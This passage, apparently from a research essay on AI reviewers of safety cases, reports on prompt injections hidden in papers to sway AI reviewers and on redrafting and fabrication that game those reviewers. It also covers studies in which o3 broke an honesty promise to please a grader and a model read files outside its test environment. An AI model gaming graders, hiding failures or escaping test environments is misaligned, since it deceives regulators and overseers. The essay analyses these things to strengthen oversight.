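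This is a weak version of the idea, because answering a question about one picture is much simpler than working out the hazards of a reactor. In *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) propose a far more thorough version, in which the assessor builds its own assurance case and uses it to evaluate the submitter's. Their example is the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

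The assessor starts from the claim that no credible fault in the equipment feeding signals to the protection system will cause that system to miss a shutdown. It then separates design from operation and maintenance. Design covers single random failures, failures that strike several parts at once, and anything nobody anticipated. For single random failures, the assessor asks whether the engineers identified them, described them correctly and dealt with them. The second question is easy to neglect. Gao and colleagues note that the operators at Fukushima knew about tsunamis and had a seawall, but had underestimated how high the water could come.

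The assessor's claim would probably not appear in the submitter's document. A submitter might argue first that the requirements are safe and then that the system meets them, with the facts about signal failures scattered across both branches. An assessor following that structure could approve each branch without noticing that the two don't fit together. A different structure makes the gap easier to see. An expert assessor familiar with US nuclear regulation confirmed that the claim reflects what assessors check, but Gao and colleagues built only part of the argument and didn't measure whether it helps anyone find more faults.

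Building a second safety case is a lot of extra work for a human assessor, but it could be fairly little work for an AI reviewer. One session would get a description of the barrier, the raw test records and reports of past accidents, and would list the hazards and the evidence needed to rule each one out. A second session would compare that list with the submitter's argument. This might help with omissions, which AI reviewers are bad at noticing, because a missing hazard would be on the list but not in the document. Researchers could test this by deleting one hazard from each of a set of safety cases and counting how often the reviewer notices, with and without its own list.

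The first session would still get most of its information about the system from the submitter. If the submitter's description leaves out that the simulator and the formal analysis use the same model of the track sensor, the AI reviewer could write an excellent list of hazards and still accept the tests as independent evidence.

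## How could submitters game an AI reviewer?

Gaming an AI reviewer means shaping a submission to win its approval without making the system safer. It ranges from outright cheating to things honest writers routinely do, such as revising a draft after criticism. Most of the framing experiments used rewritten documents that had not been tuned to a particular reviewer. A submitter seeking approval for a product has a reason to do that tuning, and can do it with little effort if the reviewer is a model the submitter can run in private.

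### Instructions hidden in the document

A language model receives both its instructions and the document it is reviewing as text, and it can mistake part of the document for an instruction. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in white text or in type too small to notice. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Most asked only for praise or acceptance, but three listed the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. Eighteen is a minimum, because an author can hide the text in the copy sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

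One author defended hiding instructions as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because a trap doesn't need to ask for a good review. Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, though, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

ICML had banned AI reviewing that year, so the instructions could only have worked on reviewers who broke the ban. ICML's *Publication Ethics* page calls them misconduct anyway, and compares them to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. The organisers found them in a handful of the papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reverse the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away.

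By 2026 conference organisers were also hiding instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that ICML did this in every submitted paper to catch people who had agreed not to use AI, and that NeurIPS did something similar. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers detected 506 reviewers who had broken that agreement and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. This suggests that hidden text could still steer at least some of the models people were using in early 2026.

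Cleaning the input should stop crude attempts to hide instructions. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in the file with the text that software reads from an image of the page, since white or microscopic type appears only in the file. This won't catch an instruction in ordinary type on page 240 of an appendix that perhaps no human will read. Safety documents for AI systems pose a further problem because their test transcripts contain text that the system under review wrote. That text could include remarks addressed to a grader even if nobody at the company put them there.

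### Twenty drafts and one reviewer

Redrafting needs no hidden text. Suppose a safety case deserves a score of 3.0, the pass mark is 4.0, and the reviewer's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draft passes only if the error is at least two standard deviations in its favour, which happens 2.3% of the time. Now suppose the submitter has a model write 20 versions with the same evidence, scores each on a private copy of the reviewer, and submits the best. If the errors on the 20 drafts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

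1 − (1 − 0.0228)²⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 100 drafts it is about 90%.

Twenty versions of one document have a lot in common, so their errors probably aren't independent. One way to model this is to write the error on draft *i* as

0.5 × (√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Dᵢ),

where C is a random quantity common to all the drafts, Dᵢ is specific to one draft, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two drafts. The last column adds a systematic bias, in which every draft gains half a point from a style the reviewer likes:

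| Correlation between drafts | One draft passes | Best of 20 passes | Best of 20 passes, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 37% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 20% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 2.3% | 7% | 34% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.9, twenty drafts help about as much as three independent ones. The bias then helps more than the extra drafts, since it alone raises a single draft's chance from 2.3% to 16%.

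The calculation assumes that the official review gives a draft the same score as the submitter's private run. If the reviewer's error is random and independent on each run, the chosen draft still has a 2.3% chance of passing when the regulator reviews it. Submitters can only exploit biases that stay the same from run to run, and averaging over runs doesn't remove those.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that redrafts in this way and tested it on more than 500 papers. It reads the AI reviewer's comments, rewrites narrative parts such as the abstract and discussion, and keeps the new version only if the reviews improve, for up to eight rounds. It is not allowed to change the data, figures or equations. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of the papers gained at least a point. A single rewrite raised scores by only about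 0.3 points. The reviewers' scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 between runs, so luck can't explain much of the gain.

In one case, the reviewer objected that a paper used only two datasets. The redrafted paper called the same two datasets complementary. The reviewer then praised them for that and softened the objection, and the score went from 3 to 6. The makers of the barrier could do the same by calling two test sites contrasting environments.

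But the system may have changed more than the presentation. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and redrafted papers without knowing which was which, and only 20 pairs met the study's threshold for having the same scientific content. The conclusions and main claims had changed most. Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with unchanged content, which seems generous. Some of the redrafted papers probably claimed more on the same evidence. A good reviewer would have marked them down for that, so the result is no more reassuring if the content did change in this way.

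When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, redrafting raised the AI reviewers' scores only to around 5.0 to 5.5. Nearly a third of the redrafting rounds made the criticism harsher, including 16% of the rounds that raised the score. A regulator who reads the list of faults should therefore be harder to game than one who looks only at the score.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) got a much weaker result in *Review Arcade*. They put 984 papers through ten rounds of redrafting, with one small open-weight model as both editor and reviewer. With cosmetic edits only, scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. When they rescored unedited papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. Letting the editor fabricate evidence worked no better than cosmetic edits, perhaps because the model tended not to do so or because the additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

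Selection is one likely reason for the difference. Hatzel and colleagues compared the tenth version with the first, while Yang's system kept the best version so far. The models and prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to selection.

Honest authors redraft against AI reviewers too. *APRES* (2026) describes a tool meant to make papers clearer, which keeps whichever version scores best and is instructed not to change the results. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), two annotators checked whether revised papers had dealt with the reviewers' original complaints, and their findings were consistent with the higher scores. Another revision system, *AppliedScientist* (2026), raised scores by 1.16 points with the reviewer it was revising against and by 0.65 with an outside one. Its developers conclude that the papers really improved. That is partly fair, but the smaller outside gain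 may also mean that much of the rise was specific to the first reviewer. The two reviewers may also use the scale differently, and they may share some tastes. A regulator can't tell from a rising score whether the submitter ran a missing test or found a better way to excuse its absence.

### Selected and invented evidence

A submitter can mislead an AI reviewer with true evidence by leaving out unfavourable results. Suppose a barrier lifts early once in every 800 approaches. A test batch of 2,400 approaches still has about a 5% chance of showing no early lifts. If the submitter runs 20 batches, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be clean, and it can report only that batch without saying anything false. An AI reviewer would have to notice that the other 19 are missing, and AI reviewers miss deletions more than any other flaw.

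Invention goes further. In Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), *BadScientist*, GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that never took place. Three OpenAI models reviewed them and averaged their scores. The researchers used two pass marks. The stricter one was set to accept about the same share of real papers as the ICLR conference did, 32%, and the looser one was slightly lower. These are percentages of the fabricated papers:

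| What the papers did | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, looser mark | A reviewer questioned their integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67 | 82 | 40 |
| Displayed elaborate statistics | 54 | 70 | 32 |
| Used all five techniques | 52 | 69 | 52 |
| Had a polished, consistent presentation | 44 | 59 | 31 |
| Included a proof with a concealed gap | 35 | 54 | 34 |
| Chose flattering comparisons | 32 | 49 | 35 |

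A made-up paper with spectacular results was about twice as likely to pass as a typical real one. The AI reviewers often flagged problems and accepted the paper anyway. When o4-mini raised an integrity concern, it still gave a passing score at least half the time, and for some types of paper every time.

Asking the models to look for fabrication didn't fix this. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, adding an integrity check to the review raised the share of papers with a warning from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures include both real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. The models correctly identified whether a paper was real or fabricated 45% to 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

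Even the best detector would be hard to use. It caught 82% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation of cheating in peer review, puts fabricated papers at 3.3% of submissions, based on surveys. At that rate, out of 1,000 papers, the detector would flag 27 of the 33 fabricated ones and about 435 real ones.

The reviewers in *BadScientist* are old models that had no tools and read each paper once. But the fabricator got no feedback from them, so a determined cheat could have done better. Later evidence is mixed. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer accepted between 5% and 41% of the papers from four AI research systems, compared with 52% of human papers that ICLR had rejected. The reviewer clearly didn't accept everything a machine wrote. But it was lenient, since it accepted about half of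 the rejected human papers, and the AI systems were trying to do research, not to deceive reviewers.

Fabrication is easier to detect from the text alone when the fabricator was careless. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) checks whether the numbers in a table fit the surrounding text, and it identified most invented tables with few false alarms. This check wouldn't help in the barrier case, because every number in that report came from a real test.

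### Writers trained to please graders

Companies increasingly use language models to draft technical documents, and training may have taught those models to aim for a grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this tendency. It is hard to measure because a model whose goal is a high score behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

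Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what graders reward. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The more the copies differ in their behaviour, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants.

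Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also rose during training on a set of coding tasks, although the trend varied between tasks.

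The study didn't involve safety documents. The models wrote code or chose between a promise and a task, the versions of o3 tested weren't the one OpenAI released, and the models' beliefs about graders were artificial. The results make it reasonable to check whether a model drafting a safety case would hide a failed test to please a regulator's AI reviewer, though they don't show that it would. Checking matters particularly because a company could end up with a document that hides a failure without anyone there intending to mislead.

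Researchers could test whether a model's beliefs about the regulator's reviewer affect how many failures it reports. They could teach one copy of the model that the reviewer rewards candour about failures, and another copy that the reviewer rewards firm conclusions. They would then give both copies the same test records and count how many failed tests each one reports.

The 9% figure also suggests a remedy, which is to have the writing model believe that the reviewer rewards admissions of failure. The model may then admit more failures, but they might not be the important ones. One trick that worked in Yang's experiment was to volunteer minor limitations, which the reviewer then repeated while dropping some of its original complaints.

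### Courting people

Some kinds of influence work on human reviewers but not on software. The conflict-of-interest rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, cover reviewers who owe the author a favour, for instance because they asked the author for a reference letter. A regulator's staff may hope to work for the companies they regulate. Submitters also learn a regulator's preferences over the years and hire its former staff as consultants.

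A submitter could privately test a thousand drafts on an AI reviewer for less than $1,000 at the price of AAAI's AI reviews, which cost less than a dollar each. A human reviewer shown that many drafts would remember the earlier versions, get suspicious and talk to colleagues.

### Making it harder

Giving reviewers access to the raw evidence is the best-supported defence against gaming. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment on detecting hidden methodological flaws in AI-generated research. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set, barely better than chance, while audits that also had access to the records of the work behind the paper were right 81.5% of the time. In *FARS* (2026), the developers of an automated research system also paired human reviews with an audit of the source files because they didn't think current AI reviewers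 were designed to detect fabrication. For the barrier, the simulator's full log would reveal the 19 missing batches, provided that the submitter can't edit the log or choose which part to hand over.

Penalties for false statements also make sense, because an audit can prove that a statement was false. Jiang and colleagues suggest that nobody should be able to accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag, which would also stop reviewers from raising a concern and then ignoring it. However, penalties are hard to impose late. ICML wouldn't reject a few papers with a conference only a week away, and a regulator would find it much harder to withdraw an AI model that millions of people already use. Penalties for false statements also don't cover a submitter who calls two test sites contrasting environments, since that isn't a false statement.

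A regulator could require submitters to disclose their earlier drafts and the AI reviews of them, though nobody seems to have tried this. In the redrafting example with independent errors, the average score of all 20 drafts would be very close to the 3.0 that the case deserves. Comparing the drafts would also show whether the evidence had changed or only the wording. However, a submitter can leave drafts out, and it would be unfair to hold a low early score against a company that later ran the missing test.

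Limits on submissions are easier to enforce but less effective. STOC is trying one for its 2027 meeting because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. No author may appear on more than five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The previous two meetings had about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 shows 1,665, though there might have been more without the cap. ICLR, which limits authors to 20 papers and most newcomers to one, points out that such limits tempt established researchers to lend their names to other people's work.

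A cap on submitted papers doesn't limit the number of private drafts behind each one. A regulator could usefully limit official attempts if the submitter has no other access to the reviewer. With three independent attempts, the unsafe barrier would have about a 7% chance of passing, compared with 37% for twenty.

STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and be visible. The conference treats a paper with no video as withdrawn, and a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule tests whether the authors understand their paper, and it is reasonable to want engineers to understand their safety case too.

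A recorded video is a weaker test than live questioning because an author can rehearse a script. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos, which would total about 700 hours if every author complied. METR found an error in Anthropic's account of how it had trained a model by asking a follow-up question, which isn't possible with a recording. An AI reviewer could help by reading the test logs and drafting awkward questions, such as why the report leaves out the fourteenth batch. A person could then ask the engineers these questions separately, before they could agree on an answer.

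### Whether to name the reviewer

Practising against a reviewer is harder if the submitter doesn't know which one it will face. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving papers redrafted for one model to a different model. The average gain fell from 1.42 points to 0.88, and to about 0.57 when the second model came from a different company. Rotating between undisclosed reviewers should therefore reduce gaming but not eliminate it. In the redrafting example, if the practice and official reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 drafts would pass about 12% of the time, down from 37%.

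There are also good arguments for openness. Submitters who can run the reviewer themselves will find and fix real faults before anyone else has to read the document. In 2026, STOC offered authors a Gemini-based tool that checked mathematical rigour, and kept the results from the committee. Outside researchers can only discover that a reviewer prefers confident writing if they know what to test. A company whose product a regulator has rejected can fairly ask what reviewed it, and a secret reviewer is hard to appeal against. Secrets also leak, which gives submitters who learn them an advantage over those who don't.

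A regulator could publish its criteria, its error rates on test documents and the models it has used in the past. It could keep secret only what a submitter would need for practice runs against the reviewer, namely the current model, its instructions and which pieces of evidence it will check. An exam board does much the same when it publishes the syllabus and past papers.

Even that much secrecy may be impossible with AI companies, because only a few models are good enough for the job and the companies under review make most of them. If a Claude model reviews a submission from Anthropic, Anthropic trained the reviewer and can run as many private reviews as it likes.

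## Would several AI reviewers, or an AI working with a human, do better?

A submitter that has learned to get documents past one AI reviewer might still fail with a second, which might also catch faults that the first misses. A regulator could therefore use models from several companies, or pair a model with a person. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the reviewers are wrong about the same documents.

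### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose *n* reviewers score a document, each reviewer's error has variance σ², and *r* is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of their average score is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the reviewers were independent, the average of *m* of them would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

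m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between reviewers' errors, r, is 0.6, five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones (5/3.4). Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7. With r = 0.1, five reviewers would be equivalent to about 3.6. Averaging reduces the errors peculiar to each reviewer, but if all five trust the barrier's faulty simulator, the resulting error remains in the average.

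The formula is about average scores. For accept-or-reject decisions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two reviewers both accept something false. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the faulty documents, that chance is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Choosing more accurate reviewers can help as much as choosing less similar ones. Suppose two reviewers each pass 20% of faulty documents. If their errors are independent, both pass only 4%, but if their errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, both pass 13.6%. Choosing a less similar pair, with r = 0.4, lowers this to 10.4%. Keeping r at 0.6 but choosing reviewers who each pass only 15% lowers it to 9.9%.

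### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are tempting, and people would probably agree on those too. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

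In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is a small version of checking whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

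All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. When at least one disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A regulator could use disagreement to decide which claims a person should look at first, as long as it doesn't treat unanimity as proof.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks, roughly twice the figure for the models. This comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If the models all read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people, their reading counts as a shared error even when it is defensible.

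Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. These are the results on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Average member right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
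| Six frontier models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from three different companies, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent reviewers. They still formed the most accurate panel on the first set of pairs, slightly ahead of the mixed panel, which was equivalent to far more independent reviewers. On a second set of 300 pairs, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A regulator that chose a panel only by its effective number of independent reviewers could select a diverse group of poor reviewers.

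Errors in the answer key may explain part of the 0.56. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of items, and two models independently make true errors on 5% of items. Both models will usually be marked wrong on the items where the key is wrong, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes hardly changed the correlation for their main panel of small models, but those models are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference.

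Correlations between pairs of reviewers also can't show how often all the reviewers fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended maths problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations. No method of combining the models' answers could have solved those problems. Finding a fault in a safety case is similarly open-ended, so there may be some faults that every available model would miss.

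None of these experiments used safety documents. In Yu's study of assurance cases, the four models' scores agreed barely more than they would by chance, but that doesn't show whether the models missed different faults.

### Reviewers from the same family

The correlation problem looks most serious when a company's own models help to assess its next one. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used tools running on Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. Various Claude models read around 400 transcripts in full, and Mythos 5 then reviewed the written assessment. Critics object that agreement between such similar models may show only that they are consistent with each other. If Claude models have all learned to treat some behaviour as harmless, the summariser will leave it out and the reviewer won't notice the omission.

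Anthropic can partly answer these concerns. Its larger models show little favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, although that test can't detect shared blind spots. People also examined the noteworthy claims from the training review and read hundreds of transcripts, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Outsiders sometimes find problems. An external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

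Some evidence suggests that a rival company's model would do better. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

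But using models from different families seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second type of classifier. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

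The critics are therefore right about shared errors, but using another company's model would help less than they might hope. These experiments are also a poor test of their main worry, because questions about facts and sentences can't show whether Claude models share a tolerance for, say, bypassing a network restriction. Such a tolerance could come from training methods that only Anthropic uses. Another advantage of a rival's model is that Anthropic didn't train it and can't inspect it from the inside.

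A regulator can catch some errors that AI reviewers share without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, both must be wrong about the same one. A regulator could ask each AI reviewer whether the barrier's tests are sufficient and, in a fresh session, whether they are insufficient. This won't catch a reviewer whose two answers are consistent but wrong.

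### People who discuss a document

Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues tested discussion between human reviewers. For *Can We Evaluate the Quality of Software Engineering Experiments?* (2010), eight experienced researchers scored four papers on nine questions, giving each question one to four points. They first worked alone, with about half an hour per paper. Later they reread the papers, wrote down reasons for their scores and agreed on joint scores in pairs. This is how far apart the highest and lowest total scores were under each method:

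| Method | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Four reviewers alone, combined | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| One pair after discussion | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Two pairs after discussion, averaged | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Two reviewers who discussed the papers were about as consistent as four who worked alone. According to the abstract, four reviewers in two discussing pairs were more reliable than eight working alone, but the conclusions call the four "almost as good". The data can't show which is right, because the study had only eight reviewers and so had no second eight-person result for each paper to compare with the first.

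Discussion may not explain all of the improvement. Kitchenham and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers had also read the papers twice, with no time limit the second time. The sample was also very small, at four papers.

The group's median total score hardly changed after discussion. It went from 16.5 to 16 for paper A and from 27 to 26 for paper D, and stayed the same for B and C. Discussion seems to have brought each pair closer to what the eight already thought on average, which is useful if the eight were right. If they all overlooked the same flaw, discussion didn't uncover it, and the study had no answer key to show whether this happened.

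Other evidence suggests that discussion can make people agree more without making them more accurate. The 43 reviewers who assessed 25 NIH grant applications worked in separate panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) reported in *Your comments are meaner than your score* that discussion brought the members of each panel closer together while the panels moved further apart. If discussion had led people to the right answer, the panels should have converged.

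Discussion should help more when one reviewer has a reason that the others can check, such as the barrier's shared sensor model. If two reviewers disagree only about how cautious to be, the more confident or senior one may just prevail. Reviewers should therefore record the faults they found and their verdicts before the meeting, so that an awkward point only one of them noticed isn't lost in the discussion.

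### One model attacks, another defends

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Most experiments have used questions about long stories that the debaters can read and quote from but the judge can't read.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters, advisers and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% when they had no help and couldn't see the story the questions were about.

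The single-adviser condition is closest to ordinary safety review, where a submitter argues for one side and nobody has the job of arguing for the other. In the experiment with human debaters, about half of the judges' mistakes after hearing a single adviser came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. After debates, nearly half came from the honest side arguing badly. Better debaters should reduce the mistakes caused by weak honest arguments, but better advisers could obscure evidence more effectively.

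Debate has helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a single adviser on every type of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Results on other tasks were mixed. All these debaters are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

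Safety cases are also much longer than the arguments in these experiments. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails, so the judge has only a vague objection to weigh against a detailed case. An honest submitter could produce such an argument by accident in a 300-page safety case.

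A debate also can't expose a problem that neither debater can detect. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may miss the same problems, and if both have only the submitter's text, neither can reveal the 19 missing test batches. The attacker should at least have the raw records. Because its role is to argue against the document, it will attack sound documents as hard as bad ones, so a regulator would need to measure how often debate leads the judge to reject a good safety case.

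### A person with an AI's advice

Regulators will probably want a person to make the final decision, but this safeguard is weaker if the person mostly agrees with the AI. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but they were still right only 45% of the time, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

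*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments across many tasks and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People seem to be better at deciding when to overrule an AI if they know the subject well enough to outperform it.

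The results are more encouraging when the AI lists possible faults and leaves the verdict to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had people hide bugs in code, and models caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many as the model alone, and the person helped mainly by removing false alarms. Code is a favourable case because a reviewer can often run it to check whether a bug is real, whereas checking an objection to a safety case may take a week and a site visit.

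The order in which the person and the AI give their views also matters. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record their own view before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a view first therefore protects a person's independence, but it may also make them less willing to reconsider.

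For finding faults, it is probably still better for the person and the AI to work independently. Suppose a person working alone finds a third of the serious faults, as the medical-journal reviewers did, and an AI finds 70%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − (0.67 × 0.30), or about 80%. If the person reads the AI's list first and checks only what is on it, the total cannot exceed 70%, and it will be lower if the person wrongly dismisses any real faults. The person should therefore finish a first list before opening the AI's, then go through the AI's objections and give a reason for each serious one they reject.

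### What cuts false acceptance

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the choice of reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers passes 30% of documents with a serious fault and rejects 10% of sound ones. In the columns marked "correlated", the three act as a single reviewer on 60% of documents and independently on the rest, which gives r = 0.6.

| Rule | Faulty documents passed, independent | Faulty documents passed, correlated | Sound documents rejected, independent | Sound documents rejected, correlated |
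|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 27% | 3% | 7% |
| All three must accept | 3% | 19% | 27% | 17% |

Majority voting mostly protects submitters from unfair rejection. With correlated errors, it reduces false acceptance only from 30% to 27%. It can also increase the chance of missing faults that most reviewers overlook. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of missing a deleted test result, a majority vote of three independent reviewers will miss it about 90% of the time.

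Requiring every reviewer to accept cuts false acceptance much more, but AI reviewers raise so many minor objections that letting any objection block approval would be unworkable. A more practical rule is to pool the serious objections and have a person check each one against the evidence. A correct objection then counts even if only one reviewer raised it.

Pooling AI reviewers' objections only works when someone can tell which objection is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but that is weak evidence that the group knew nearly all the answers. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. An objection that someone can check, such as a claim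 that the fire suppression system doesn't exist, is more useful than a vote.

Averaging repeated runs of one model mostly makes its verdicts more consistent. Discussion between reviewers probably does the same, unless it includes checking the evidence. Debate may reduce false acceptance when the debater attacking the case has records that the judge hasn't seen, but nobody seems to have tried it on a complete safety case. The best-supported arrangement is for a person to review the document first and then check an AI's list of faults, though most of the evidence for this comes from reviews of computer code.

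Giving reviewers different evidence might help more than using models from different companies. One could read the barrier's raw test logs, another its incident records and a third the simulator's documentation, each without seeing the others' conclusions. The third would have a good chance of finding the shared sensor model, which five reviewers could all miss if they read only the safety case. None of the experiments on correlated errors varied the evidence in this way.

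## What should an AI reviewer have to show before its verdict counts?

Matching a human panel's scores is a weak test of an AI reviewer, because experts agree so little with each other. The mean reliability for journal reviewers is 0.34, and at that level even a perfect reviewer's scores would correlate with one person's at only about 0.58.

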